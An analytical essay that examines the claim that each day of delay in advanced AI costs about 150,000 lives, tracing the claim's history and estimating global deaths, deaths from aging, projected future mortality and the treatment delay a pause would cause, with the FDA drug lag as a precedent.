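# Estimating deaths from aging and disease during a delay in advanced AI

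## The claim that delaying AI costs 150,000 lives a day

About 150,000 people die around the world every day, most of them from disease and the effects of old age. Some people who oppose slowing the development of artificial intelligence argue that advanced AI would produce medicine able to prevent most of those deaths, so each day of delay results in about 150,000 deaths. "Advanced AI" here means AI that can do research at least as well as human experts. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, when it far exceeds human ability, superintelligence.

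The argument is a reply to people who want a pause, meaning a deliberate slowing or halt of AI development. Some of them now run AI companies. *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI development was advancing at an unsafe pace. If the arithmetic is right, a one-year pause would lead to nearly 55 million deaths.

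### Who makes the claim, and how

The most careful version of the claim comes from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who rejects the conclusion usually drawn from it. In 2023, after a Twitter user named Josh Cason objected to calls for an AI moratorium, she wrote an essay on the costs of caution for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. "Approximately 150,000 people die worldwide every day," she wrote, and sufficiently advanced medical technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. She expected AI to supply that technology by adding hundreds of millions of researchers to a field that has tens of thousands, so a cancer cure otherwise due in 2200 might come within years.

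Piper still wanted to slow down, even though her grandparents were in their nineties and she thought hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She considered the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe too high, at least until people work out how to build such systems safely. But she objected to a lazy argument on her own side, which asks why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys. If AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone, she argued, it could also become powerful enough to cure many diseases, so advocates of caution ought to admit that slowing down would lead to deaths AI could have prevented.

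In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He gave no number and expressed no doubt. His examples are car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, though most people die of other causes. An estimate of deaths can show how many people would live longer if a treatment came sooner, but it can't establish murder. Whether those who slow the work have killed anyone, or have only chosen an option that does serious harm, is a separate moral question, and a larger estimate doesn't make the answer clearer. Fortune (2023) raised more practical objections, questioning whether anyone was seriously asking to slow down AI in science and medicine and pointing to the lives that AI might end.

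The computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that AI will make people immortal, so "every month we delay its progress costs 5 million lives," or about 164,000 a day. The journalist Peter Clarke, who quoted the line approvingly in Merion West, checked it against yearly death totals. Over 60 million people die in a typical recent year, and 69 million died in 2021, which supports the monthly figure. But Clarke checked only the number of deaths, and the claim depends far more on whether AI will make people immortal. He supported that part with an analogy, arguing that the toilet has saved over a billion lives by preventing the spread of disease, so impeding it would have been wrong, and that AI could save far more. However, the toilet's benefits are well established, and AI does not yet have a comparable medical record to judge by.

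In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an even higher figure of 170,000 deaths a day if nobody builds superintelligence. He weighs these deaths against the chance that AI kills everyone. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass, an analogy he prefers to the popular one with Russian roulette. Each day without surgery carries a small risk of death, and these risks add up. The operation carries a much larger risk on a single day, but success brings many more years in better health. A patient might reasonably wait for a better surgeon, though not forever. In Bostrom's model of how long to wait, accepting a high risk of catastrophe is often best for people alive today, and in many cases there is also room for a brief pause just before full deployment.

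### Where the argument came from

Both the number and the reasoning predate the current AI industry and go back at least to the transhumanists of the 1990s, who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including death. Many expected a "Singularity", when smarter-than-human minds would arrive and bring extremely rapid technological change. Yudkowsky (1996) offered an interim meaning of life when announcing a web page titled *Staring Into The Singularity*: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

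Two years later Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued on the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist forum, about how fast to pursue the Singularity. Bostrom held that if it matters morally that living people reach the post-Singularity world, then it matters when the Singularity comes and how hard people push for it. Yudkowsky (1998), replying in the thread *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, asked whether he meant that they should push harder "given that 150,000 people die every day". Bostrom had also thought it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if that would dramatically raise everyone's chance of surviving it. Yudkowsky answered that delay would more probably make things much worse, because the longer the Singularity took, the likelier humanity was to wipe itself out first.

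In 1998, the death count was already part of the trade-off that people argue about now. It was not yet Yudkowsky's main reason for hurrying, since he wrote in the same message that he did not morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so. But in January 2001, in a message headed *more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed stopping "the 150,000 lives/day planetary death rate" among the primary moral drivers behind the Singularity. He added that this had been his position since he first heard the word, which is hard to reconcile with his 1998 message. He and Bostrom have since more or less swapped positions. Bostrom's 2026 paper opens by arguing against a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI.

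In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom listed the "elimination of aging and disease" among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, along with space travel and very powerful computers. He also considered whether development should go faster or slower, and recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought it should come before other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology in the hands of warring states, because it could protect humanity from them. This, rather than the deaths of the old and sick, was his deciding reason.

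The other paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), is about the losses from delay itself. Bostrom estimated how many people could live around the stars of the local supercluster of galaxies, and concluded that every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives, on his most conservative assumptions. He still argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would use up less than 1% of the time available, whereas extinction would lose all of it, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

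This reasoning gives full weight to people who do not exist yet. Near the end of the paper, Bostrom considered the same question on a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now, not on those who might be born later. Extinction would still be terrible on that view. It would cut short the lives of about six billion people (the population when he wrote) by an average of perhaps 40 years each, and they would lose whatever chance they had of living to see radical life extension. People who die of old age first also lose that chance, so Bostrom concluded that someone who holds this view has reason to care about speed and has to balance deaths from catastrophe against deaths from aging. The 150,000-a-day claim makes the most sense as a person-affecting argument, because if future people count too, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs those deaths.

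Campaigners against aging were meanwhile making a similar argument that didn't involve AI. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Bostrom (2005) represents aging as a dragon that eats people. The dragon comes to demand eighty thousand people a day, and the king, who worries more about the logistics than the deaths, has a railway built to carry the victims to the mountain. Fight Aging!, a blog that promotes longevity research, put the number of deaths that medicine might have prevented at fifty million for every year of delay (*The Fable Of The Dragon-Tyrant*). It was referring to society's slowness to fund and pursue a cure, but the modern claim makes nearly the same argument about a pause in AI development.

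### The premises

Getting from a death count to the cost of a pause takes six premises:

1. The count is right. About 150,000 people die each day, and would go on dying at about that rate if no new treatments arrived. These are the baseline deaths.
2. New medicine could prevent those deaths.
3. Advanced AI would bring that medicine.
4. Testing and distribution would not absorb the time that AI saves.
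5. A pause would hold the medicine back for as long as the pause itself lasts.
6. Deaths are the right unit to count.

Several of these can be partly true, and the shortfalls multiply. If the new medicine could prevent half of the baseline deaths, half of the people who need it get it, and each month of pause delays it by half a month, then one day of pause results in 18,750 deaths, an eighth of 150,000. The halves are arbitrary, but they show that these assumptions can matter much more than whether the daily count is 150,000 or 170,000, a difference of about 13%.

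Piper's phrase "in some sense" leaves open how many of the deaths medicine could prevent. She mentions that five million families a year bury a child under five, which is nearly 14,000 deaths a day. A commenter on the essay at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, pointed out that cures for many of the world's worst diseases already exist, but the people who need them can't afford them. Better research does little to prevent those deaths unless it also makes treatment cheaper or easier to deliver. Some people would also die even with superb medicine. Bostrom's simplest model assumes that everyone would face the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. In a world of eight billion people, that is still about 15,000 deaths a day.

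Another commenter doubted that hundreds of millions of extra researchers would help as much as Piper hoped, because a shortage of researchers is often not the bottleneck. Scientists designed the covid vaccine in almost no time, but human trials, manufacturing and distribution took far longer. The best reply in that discussion was that such delays don't change much. If AGI arrives in 2035 and trials and production take five more years, a cancer cure would still come in 2040 instead of 2200. AI might also find ways to speed up the trials. The size of the remaining gain depends on when the cure would have come without AI, and Piper's date of 2200 is an illustration, not a forecast.

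Domingos converts a month of delayed AI directly into a month of deaths, but the death toll depends on the treatment delay, which is how much later life-saving treatments arrive because of a pause. This delay can be shorter than the pause, for instance if biologists use the time to get more out of the AI they already have. It can also be longer, if a halt scatters research teams that then take years to rebuild. Its length depends heavily on which AI work stops. One forum commenter thought that caution about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, need not slow down medical AI at all. Another replied that the most valuable medical advances may require AGI, and that language models may lead to it. If that is right, *Fortune*'s question about who wants to slow AI in medicine applies to anyone who wants to slow general-purpose AI, even if they don't intend to slow medical progress.

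The number's meaning depends on whether it counts deaths or years of life. A count of deaths gives equal weight to one of Piper's grandparents, who are in their nineties, and a child under five. A treatment for a single disease might give the grandparent two or three more years and the child seventy. If medicine could reverse aging, that difference would shrink, and both might live for centuries more. Bostrom avoids this problem in his 2026 paper by comparing expected years of life instead of deaths.

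## Counting the world's deaths and sorting them by cause

The claim's figure of 150,000 deaths a day is too low. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), its official population estimates and projections, puts deaths in 2024 at 62.4 million, or about 170,000 a day. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page updated with the same data, gives 63 million for 2025. The UN projects 63.6 million deaths for 2026, or about 174,000 a day.

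The other main source is the Global Burden of Disease study, run by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. Its total for 2023 is 60.0 million deaths, according to *Causes of Death*, a page on the statistics site Our World in Data. That is about 164,000 a day, or five million a month, the same as Domingos's figure. Part of the gap between the two sources comes from comparing different years, since the UN's total rises by about 600,000 a year. The rest, a little under two million deaths or about 3%, is a difference between the estimates themselves.

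### How the estimates are made

Both totals are estimates rather than counts of death certificates, because many countries leave a large share of deaths unregistered. For 120 countries, the UN's demographers had good enough records to work from, mostly death registers, but they still had to correct for missing deaths, smooth out yearly noise and fill gaps in the series. For the other 117 countries and territories, they relied on models, according to the United Nations methodology report.

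A life table lists the chance of dying at each age. Demographers use a model life table, which is a standard pattern of these chances, where local records are poor. The UN usually estimates the chance that a child dies before age five and the chance that a 15-year-old dies before 60, then picks the model table that fits. The evidence on adults comes partly from surveys that ask people whether their siblings, parents or spouses are still alive, and partly from comparing successive censuses. If a country registers at least 60% of its deaths, the UN also uses the register and scales it up to account for the missing deaths. For example, if a country registers 80% of deaths, the UN divides the recorded death rate by 0.8. For nine countries, the only input to the model was the death rate among small children, so the adult death rates came entirely from the model.

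The data are also weak for the very old, who matter most to an argument about aging. People often misstate their age in censuses and death registers, and these errors tend to make death rates at high ages look lower than they are. The UN's analysts sometimes fit a curve to the death rates of somewhat younger people and extend it to older ages, or they may use the pattern from countries with better records.

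The Global Burden of Disease team estimates what people died of as well as how many died, which is harder than estimating the total alone. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) draws on 55,761 data sources. Where doctors don't certify deaths, the team uses verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives about the person's last illness and researchers work out a likely cause. For 214 of the causes, the team runs a program that fits many statistical models, tests how well each one predicts data left out of the fitting, and combines the results. The team also corrected records from the pandemic years in which doctors had attributed covid deaths to other causes.

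These two totals are not independent. Both teams use many of the same kinds of registers, censuses and surveys, and the UN's inputs include a few life tables from an earlier round of the Global Burden of Disease study. Both totals could therefore be wrong in the same direction in countries with little data, so their closeness is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if they were independent. But even an error of 5% would change the daily count by fewer than 10,000 deaths.

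### Where 150,000 came from

A rate of 150,000 deaths a day comes to 54.75 million a year. That fits the late 1990s, when Yudkowsky was already using the number on the Extropians list. By 2002 the world had about 57 million deaths a year, or 156,000 a day, so the figure was slightly out of date. No single study seems to be its source, but dividing the yearly totals of that period by 365 and rounding gives the same number.

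Other life-extension advocates used similar numbers. *Death is an Outrage*, an essay by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas published on Fight Aging!, puts natural deaths at 52 million in one year, or about 142,000 a day. Freitas compared this toll with the 1918 influenza pandemic, which by his figures killed fewer than half as many people.

Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who argues that medicine could repair the damage of aging, probably did the most to spread the number. In *Aubrey de Grey doesn't want you to die*, Zuckerman (2006) took notes on one of his talks and recorded that 150,000 people die of old age each day. That was roughly the total for all causes, including malaria and car crashes, so either de Grey misspoke or Zuckerman's notes left out a qualification. In *Ending Aging*, de Grey and Rae (2007) separated the two figures, writing that around 150,000 people die each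 day and that "about two-thirds die of aging", which makes 100,000. De Grey has put the share in industrialized countries at about 90%.

Other writers then repeated both numbers. A post on the blog of the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics, used the 100,000 figure to argue for perhaps a thousand times more funding for aging research. "Every year we delay finding a cure, 30 million people die," it reads, although 100,000 a day is 36.5 million a year.

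World deaths have risen since then, mainly because there are more people and more of them are old. If two thirds is still the right share, de Grey's 100,000 a day should now be about 114,000.

The worst years of the pandemic are a poor baseline for updating these figures. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) puts deaths in 2020 about 5 million above those in 2019, and 2021 was worse. The 69 million deaths that Clarke found for 2021 are therefore too high for an ordinary year.

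### Causes and ages

Our World in Data gives the percentage of the 60.0 million deaths in 2023 due to each cause. The death counts below are those percentages multiplied by that total.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Deaths in 2023 | Deaths a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncommunicable diseases | 75% | 45 million | 123,000 |
| of which heart diseases | 32% | 19 million | 53,000 |
| of which cancers | 18% | 11 million | 30,000 |
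| Infectious diseases | 14% | 8.4 million | 23,000 |
| Maternal, newborn and nutritional causes | 3.6% | 2.2 million | 5,900 |
| Accidents | about 4% | 2.4 million | 6,600 |
| Suicide | 1.3% | 0.8 million | 2,100 |
| Homicide and war | under 1% | under 0.6 million | under 1,600 |

Noncommunicable diseases don't spread from person to person, and most develop slowly. Two of them, heart disease and cancer, account for half of all deaths. Accidents, suicide and violence account for about 6%, or some 10,000 deaths a day. Even perfect treatment of disease wouldn't prevent those deaths, unless doctors also became much better at saving injured people.

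The table assigns each death to one cause, although a death can have several. An old person may have heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease, and die after catching influenza. The categories also overlap, since some infections cause cancers, as papillomavirus does in the cervix, and influenza raises the risk of a heart attack. Curing one disease won't necessarily save everyone whose death is counted under it, because many of them have another illness that could soon kill them.

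About five million children under five die each year, roughly 8% of all deaths, and hardly any of them die from causes related to aging. The United Nations estimates that the number of these child deaths fell below 5 million for the first time in 2023. Countries whose populations are still growing account for 95% of them. In 2019, infections such as pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria killed about 2.2 million young children, and premature birth and other problems around birth killed 1.9 million. Vaccines, rehydration, basic drugs and better newborn care could already prevent many of these deaths.

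The average age at death shows how much the mix of deaths differs between regions. The GBD 2023 collaborators estimate that it was 63.4 years worldwide in 2023, up from 46.8 in 1990. In high-income countries it was 80.9 for women and 74.8 for men, compared with 38.0 for women and 35.6 for men in sub-Saharan Africa. These averages are not life expectancies, and the African ones are so low partly because the population is young, so children make up a large share of those who die. Still, they show why de Grey's 90% for rich countries can't be applied to the whole world. A treatment for aging would address a much smaller share of the about 2.8 million deaths a year in Nigeria than of the 1.6 million in Japan.

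### What counts as a death from aging

The table does not list aging as a cause of death, so counting deaths from aging requires a definition. At least three definitions are reasonable, and they give very different totals.

One definition of deaths from aging includes deaths from diseases that mainly affect older people. De Grey has used a version of this definition. In an interview quoted in Big Think's *The Future of Immortality*, he describes the 100,000 people in his estimate as dying "from causes that young adults rarely die of". In France in 1999, the death rate from respiratory disease was 24 times higher at ages 40 to 44 than at 20 to 24, and almost 440 times higher at 60 to 64. Death rates from accidents and violence rise much more slowly with age, so this definition would mostly exclude them.

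The nearest existing category is noncommunicable disease, which accounts for 75% of deaths. It is only a rough match because it includes childhood cancers and congenital heart defects and leaves out the pneumonia and falls that kill many frail people. Its share is also higher than de Grey's two thirds. Part of that difference may be a real change since 2007, because infectious diseases have declined and populations have aged.

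Another way is to count every death above a chosen age. The United Nations reports that people aged 80 or over made up 17% of deaths in 1995 and projects that they will make up more than half by the late 2050s. A straight line between those points gives a share of about a third today. This definition is simple, but it counts an 83-year-old who dies in a car crash and leaves out a 70-year-old who dies of a stroke. The result also depends heavily on the age chosen. A cutoff at 70, the age before which health researchers often call deaths premature, would give a larger share.

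The definition that fits the biology best compares death rates. If nobody aged, adults of every age would presumably die at about the rate of young adults, so deaths from aging are the ones in excess of that rate. Leaving out children under five, whose deaths have other causes, the share is

(D − C − r × N) / D

where D is all deaths, C is deaths under five, r is the yearly death rate of young adults, and N is the number of people aged five or over. Take 62.4 million for D, 5 million for C and about 7.5 billion for N. For r, Bostrom's figure for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is 0.07%, which would mean about 5.3 million deaths a year without aging. That leaves 52 million deaths from aging, or 84% of the total.

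The answer is sensitive to r. Doubling it to 0.14% lowers the share to 75%, which happens to equal the share for noncommunicable diseases. Tripling it to 0.21% lowers the share to 67%, de Grey's two thirds. There is a good case for using a rate above 0.07%, because 0.07% leaves in some deaths that have nothing to do with age. For example, when a 30-year-old in a poor country dies of tuberculosis, the death adds to the excess over a healthy person's death rate in a rich country, even though it comes from poverty and infection. Using each country's own young-adult death rate would be better still, because it would remove more of these deaths.

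Without the subtraction for young children, the share rises to 91%. That can be a fair estimate of the share of deaths that would not occur if everyone had the mortality of a healthy young adult, but it includes deaths that would not normally be attributed to aging, such as a newborn's death from an infection.

The next table applies each share to the UN's total for 2024.

| Definition of a death from aging | Share of all deaths | Deaths a day |
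|---|---|---|
| Death at age 80 or over | about a third | 57,000 |
| De Grey and Rae's estimate | two thirds | 114,000 |
| Death from a noncommunicable disease | 75% | 128,000 |
| Excess over a healthy young adult's death rate, without under-fives | 84% | 142,000 |

The highest share is about two and a half times the lowest, while the UN and the Global Burden of Disease study differ by only a few percent on total deaths. The definition behind an estimate of deaths from aging therefore matters more than the database. The age cutoff is the least suitable definition, since aging clearly contributes to many deaths before 80. The disease and death-rate methods suggest that between two thirds and five sixths of deaths come from aging. The figure in Zuckerman's notes, 150,000 deaths a day from aging itself, would require a share of 88% even with today's higher total.

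### Deaths in the years when treatments might arrive

Nobody expects a cure for aging this year, so a pause in AI development now would postpone treatments due later, in, say, 2035 or 2045. The relevant number is how many people will be dying in those later years.

The 2024 edition is still the UN's latest set of projections. The UN normally publishes a new edition every two years, but in October 2026 the United Nations Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report. Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024), which tracks the dataset, reports one interim change, to the figures for Togo, and gives July 2027 as the expected date of the next update.

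In those projections, yearly deaths rise to about 123 million in 2100, nearly double the present number. The UN's projections of births and population give an estimate of deaths in the years between. Migration cancels out worldwide, so a year's deaths equal its births minus population growth. In 2025 there were about 132 million births and the population grew by about 69 million, which leaves about 63 million deaths.

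Ritchie and Mathieu report that the UN expects births to stay at around 135 million a year for the next two decades and then decline slowly. The UN expects the population to peak in 2084, when deaths catch up with births. If yearly growth shrinks evenly from 69 million to zero by then, subtracting it from births gives about 78 million deaths in 2035 and 89 million in 2045. This assumption is a fair approximation, because it would add about 2 billion people to today's 8.2 billion, close to the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion.

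Those two results are probably a little high. The United Nations expects the youthful age structure of today's population to add about 1.4 billion people by 2054, or 79% of all growth in that period. That implies total growth of about 1.8 billion, or 59 million a year. With 135 million births a year, deaths would average 76 million a year between 2024 and 2054, compared with about 83 million if growth declined evenly. Safer estimates are 75 million deaths for 2035 and 85 million for 2045. By 2060, births might fall to 128 million and growth to 28 million, which would leave about 100 million deaths.

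| Year | Deaths in the year | Deaths a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62.4 million | 170,000 | UN |
| 2035 | about 75 million | 205,000 | Births minus growth |
| 2045 | about 85 million | 233,000 | Births minus growth |
| 2060 | about 100 million | 273,000 | Births minus growth |
| 2100 | about 123 million | 337,000 | UN |

The figures for 2035, 2045 and 2060 could easily be off by 5 million or so, but the upward trend is clear. If treatments were due in 2045 and arrived a year late, about 85 million people would die in that year, compared with the 55 million implied by 150,000 a day. People who quote the older daily figure to argue against delay are therefore understating this part of their case.

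Deaths will rise even though people will live longer, because the large generations born in the second half of the twentieth century are reaching old age. The UN projects that life expectancy at birth will increase from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. By the mid-2030s, about 265 million people will be aged 80 or over. The share of deaths from aging should therefore grow along with the total, under any of the definitions above.

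Projections of deaths are in one way more reliable than projections of population, because changes in birth rates take a long time to affect deaths among the old. Even the people who will die at 80 in 2100 have already been born. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing. It now expects a peak below 10.3 billion in 2084, and much of that revision came from lower birth rates.

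Medical progress is harder to allow for. Baseline deaths are supposed to leave out new treatments, but the UN assumes that death rates will keep falling as they have in the past, and some of that fall will come from new drugs and better care. An estimate based on these projections already includes the progress medicine would make without advanced AI, so it should credit AI only with the additional deaths prevented.

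## Comparing two dates on which a cure might arrive

We can estimate the deaths caused by delaying a treatment by comparing two futures, one in which it arrives on a certain date and one in which it arrives some years later. Deaths that happen in both futures cancel out, leaving only those that the earlier arrival would have prevented.

### The shifted curve

On a graph of the number of deaths the treatment prevents each year, the line stays at zero until the treatment arrives, climbs as more people get it, and levels off at some height, H. If the treatment arrives D years late but then spreads just as it would have, the new line has the same shape but lies D years further to the right. The area between the two lines is the number of deaths due to the delay.

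That area is D × H, however long the climb takes. If we cut the gap into thin horizontal strips, each strip runs from the point where the original line reaches a given height to the point where the delayed line reaches the same height, so it is D years long. The strips stack from zero up to H, so their total area is D × H.

A numerical check gives the same answer. Suppose a treatment that would eventually prevent 50 million deaths a year arrives in 2045 instead of 2040. If everyone gets it as soon as it arrives, the delay causes 50 million additional deaths a year for five years, or 250 million in total. If uptake instead grows steadily over ten years, the gap in deaths prevented per year rises to 25 million by 2045, stays there until 2050, and falls to zero by 2055, which also adds up to 250 million deaths.

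| Period | Deaths due to the delay, instant uptake | Deaths due to the delay, ten-year uptake |
|---|---|---|
| 2040–2045 | 250 million | 62.5 million |
| 2045–2050 | 0 | 125 million |
| 2050–2055 | 0 | 62.5 million |
| Total | 250 million | 250 million |

A delay matters just as much when new medicines spread slowly. In this example, uptake that takes ten years instead of being immediate results in another 250 million deaths. But uptake takes ten years whether or not the treatment is late, so the delay doesn't cause those deaths.

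It is also a mistake to treat a delay as a permanent loss. Clarke does this with the toilet analogy in Merion West, blaming anyone who impeded the toilet for all of the billion lives it has saved so far. If people had started using toilets a year later, about one year's worth of those lives would have been lost.

H should count prevented deaths net of postponed ones, because people whom a treatment saves in 2041 will still die eventually. If the treatment gives them only three more years, their deaths will soon start to offset the newly prevented ones.

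*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* applies the same geometry to the whole human future, measuring the value of a change by the area between the original curve and the altered one. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes a burst of progress that leaves every kind of progress a year ahead of where it would have been. An AI pause would hold back some things while populations kept aging, governments kept building hospitals, and biologists kept working, so it isn't quite the reverse of such a burst.

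### When the whole curve does not shift

According to the estimates given earlier, baseline deaths rise by about a million a year from roughly 80 million in 2040. If the treatment would prevent 60% of them, a five-year delay results in about 248 million additional deaths with instant uptake and 263 million with ten-year uptake. When baseline deaths are rising, slower uptake gives a higher total because it shifts the losses into years when more people are dying. The two totals differ by only 6%, so D × H is still a good approximation if H comes from the right decade.

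A sudden change in mortality would matter much more. Bostrom suggests that AI systems just short of superintelligence might help people make bioweapons or set off a major war, in which case more people would die during the wait. These systems might also lead to medical breakthroughs that make waiting safer, though he doubts these would reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines need trials and then time to reach most of the world. In his example of a large improvement, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now, because it would mean five years at the full risk and 45 years at a tenth of it.

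The delayed curve can also be steeper than the original. Suppose health services use the extra five years to train staff and build clinics, so that uptake takes five years instead of ten. Both curves then reach full height in 2050. The delay shrinks from five years for the first patients to zero for the last, averaging two and a half years, so 125 million lives are lost instead of 250 million. In general, the number of lives lost equals H times the average delay across all the strips.

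Some of the necessary work may not depend on advanced AI. A trial of an AI-designed drug can't begin until the drug exists, so delaying AI delays the trial too. But regulators might first want a reliable test of whether a person's aging has slowed, and researchers could spend years validating one without advanced AI. If the drug would be ready in 2040 and the test only in 2043, patients would have to wait until 2043 anyway, so delaying the drug to 2045 would add two years to their wait instead of five. If the test took until 2046, the same delay would not add to their wait.

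### A cure that would come without AI

People might also find the cure by another route. Let A be the year when treatment would arrive with the help of advanced AI, and B the year when an equally good treatment would arrive without it. Patients get whichever comes first. If the AI route slips by D years, then

treatment delay = min(A + D, B) − min(A, B)

where "min" means the earlier of the two dates.

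If A = 2040 and D = 5, AI would deliver the treatment in 2045 instead of 2040. If researchers without advanced AI would need until 2100, their work doesn't shorten the delay, which remains five years. If they would succeed in 2043, patients get the treatment then, and the delay is three years. At 50 million deaths a year, this reduces the number of deaths from the delay from 250 million to 150 million. If they would succeed before 2040, AI isn't needed and the delay is zero.

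The formula also means that even a permanent ban on advanced AI can delay treatment by no more than B − A, which is 60 years in the first example. People who think that humans alone would never cure aging see no such limit, and this belief accounts for much of the disagreement about very long pauses. For short pauses, it hardly matters whether B is 2100 or 2200.

Nobody knows B, and using its average date overstates the expected treatment delay. If 2043 and 2100 are equally likely, the average date is about 2071, which gives a delay of five years. But the delay is three years if B is 2043 and five if B is 2100, so the expected delay is four. The right method is to calculate the delay for each possible date and then average the delays.

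B also differs between causes of death. For the many child deaths that existing medicine could prevent, B is in the past, so a delay in inventing new medicine would add few such deaths. For Alzheimer's disease, B may be many decades away. An estimate that applies one date to every death will therefore be too high for some causes and too low for others.

One reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper complained that he modelled eight scenarios of progress in AI safety but gave no probability that biotechnology would extend lives without superintelligence. The criticism is fair for a paper about when to launch, though it affects his short delays less than his long ones. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would make it reasonable to wait longer, but said that such progress had been slow so far and that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up. If so, a pause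 that also stopped the AI that biologists use would push B back as well.

### When the deaths would happen

The victims of a pause in AI development are the people a treatment would have saved had it arrived on time, though people often argue as if they were those who die during the pause. Suppose governments halt AI development for all of 2027, and treatments that would have arrived in 2040 come in 2041. About 64 million people will die in 2027, but no treatment would have reached them that year even without the halt. The delay instead takes the lives of people who would have been among the first patients in 2040. With slow uptake, some of them die in the late 2040s.

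This is why the calculation uses projected deaths and not today's. It also means that the number of deaths isn't fixed when the pause ends. People would still have 12 years to make up the lost time, for example by running trials faster or preparing factories. And if the treatments turn out not to work, the pause will have caused no deaths in this way.

In his basic model, Bostrom assumes that mortality drops as soon as superintelligence launches, so the deaths from a delay occur during the wait. This simplification is reasonable, because moving the deaths to a later date doesn't by itself change their number. But he also gives everyone a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch, to match an average remaining life of 40 years, and this greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait. In a world of 8.2 billion people, it would mean about 205 million deaths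 a year, more than three times the real figure, because real deaths are concentrated among the old.

### The precedent of slow drug approval

Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were counting deaths from delay long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Approval slowed, and new drugs often reached patients in Europe years before Americans, a delay critics called the drug lag. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* puts their complaint as a question: if a newly approved drug will start saving lives tomorrow, "how many people died yesterday waiting for the agency to act?"

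Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, used the shifted curve explicitly. He wrote that if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year leads to about 1,000 deaths. He looked at how far US death rates from diseases such as stroke and tuberculosis fell between 1950 and 1977, and asked medical experts how much of the fall was due to new drugs. From this he estimated that delaying all new drugs by a year would lead to 37,000 to 76,000 American deaths per decade. He called the inputs "best guess" estimates and warned that the method may overstate the deaths. For example, drugs for high blood pressure went largely unused for more than a decade after approval, until a public education campaign encouraged people to take them. Approving them a year earlier might not have brought that campaign forward.

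Gieringer's most detailed case is timolol, a beta blocker, which is a type of drug that reduces strain on the heart. In 1981 Norwegian researchers published a trial of timolol in 1,884 heart attack survivors. According to a later review, *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure*, 21.9% of those taking a placebo died, compared with 13.3% of those taking timolol. The FDA approved timolol for such patients seven months after the trial was published and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer applied that yearly estimate to the seven months and got 4,000 to 5,800 deaths.

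He then gave a second estimate, counting from 1974, the date of evidence cited by the pharmacologist William Wardell that beta blockers prevent second heart attacks. That makes the delay seven years and the number of deaths 45,000 to 70,000. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* uses an FDA figure of up to 17,000 lives a year to estimate as many as 100,000 deaths. The highest of these estimates is 25 times the lowest, mostly because they count the delay from different dates. The low estimate has better support, because the high ones depend on the FDA acting on the evidence of the mid-1970s, before the large trials of 1981 and 1982.

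There are other reasons to doubt the high figures. The FDA had approved another beta blocker, propranolol, in 1968, so American doctors could already have prescribed it to heart attack survivors. Gieringer acknowledged this in a footnote and replied that doctors are reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. That may be true, but a trial of propranolol also ended early in 1981 because the drug worked so well. An official at the US heart institute told Time, in *Hope after heart attacks*, that regular use of propranolol could save at least 6,500 lives a year. Doctors had been able to prescribe it for 13 years, so a lack of convincing evidence must have held them back at least as much as a lack of approved drugs.

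Uptake was slow even after the trials. The Hospitalist's *Beta-Blockers and Acute Myocardial Infarction* says beta blockers took nearly 20 years to become standard treatment after a heart attack. Slow uptake alone doesn't refute Gieringer, because D × H still holds if the delay shifts the whole uptake curve later. But if doctors would have reached full use around 2000 whatever the approval date, the average delay was 3.5 months rather than seven, and his lower estimate shrinks to between 1,900 and 2,900 deaths.

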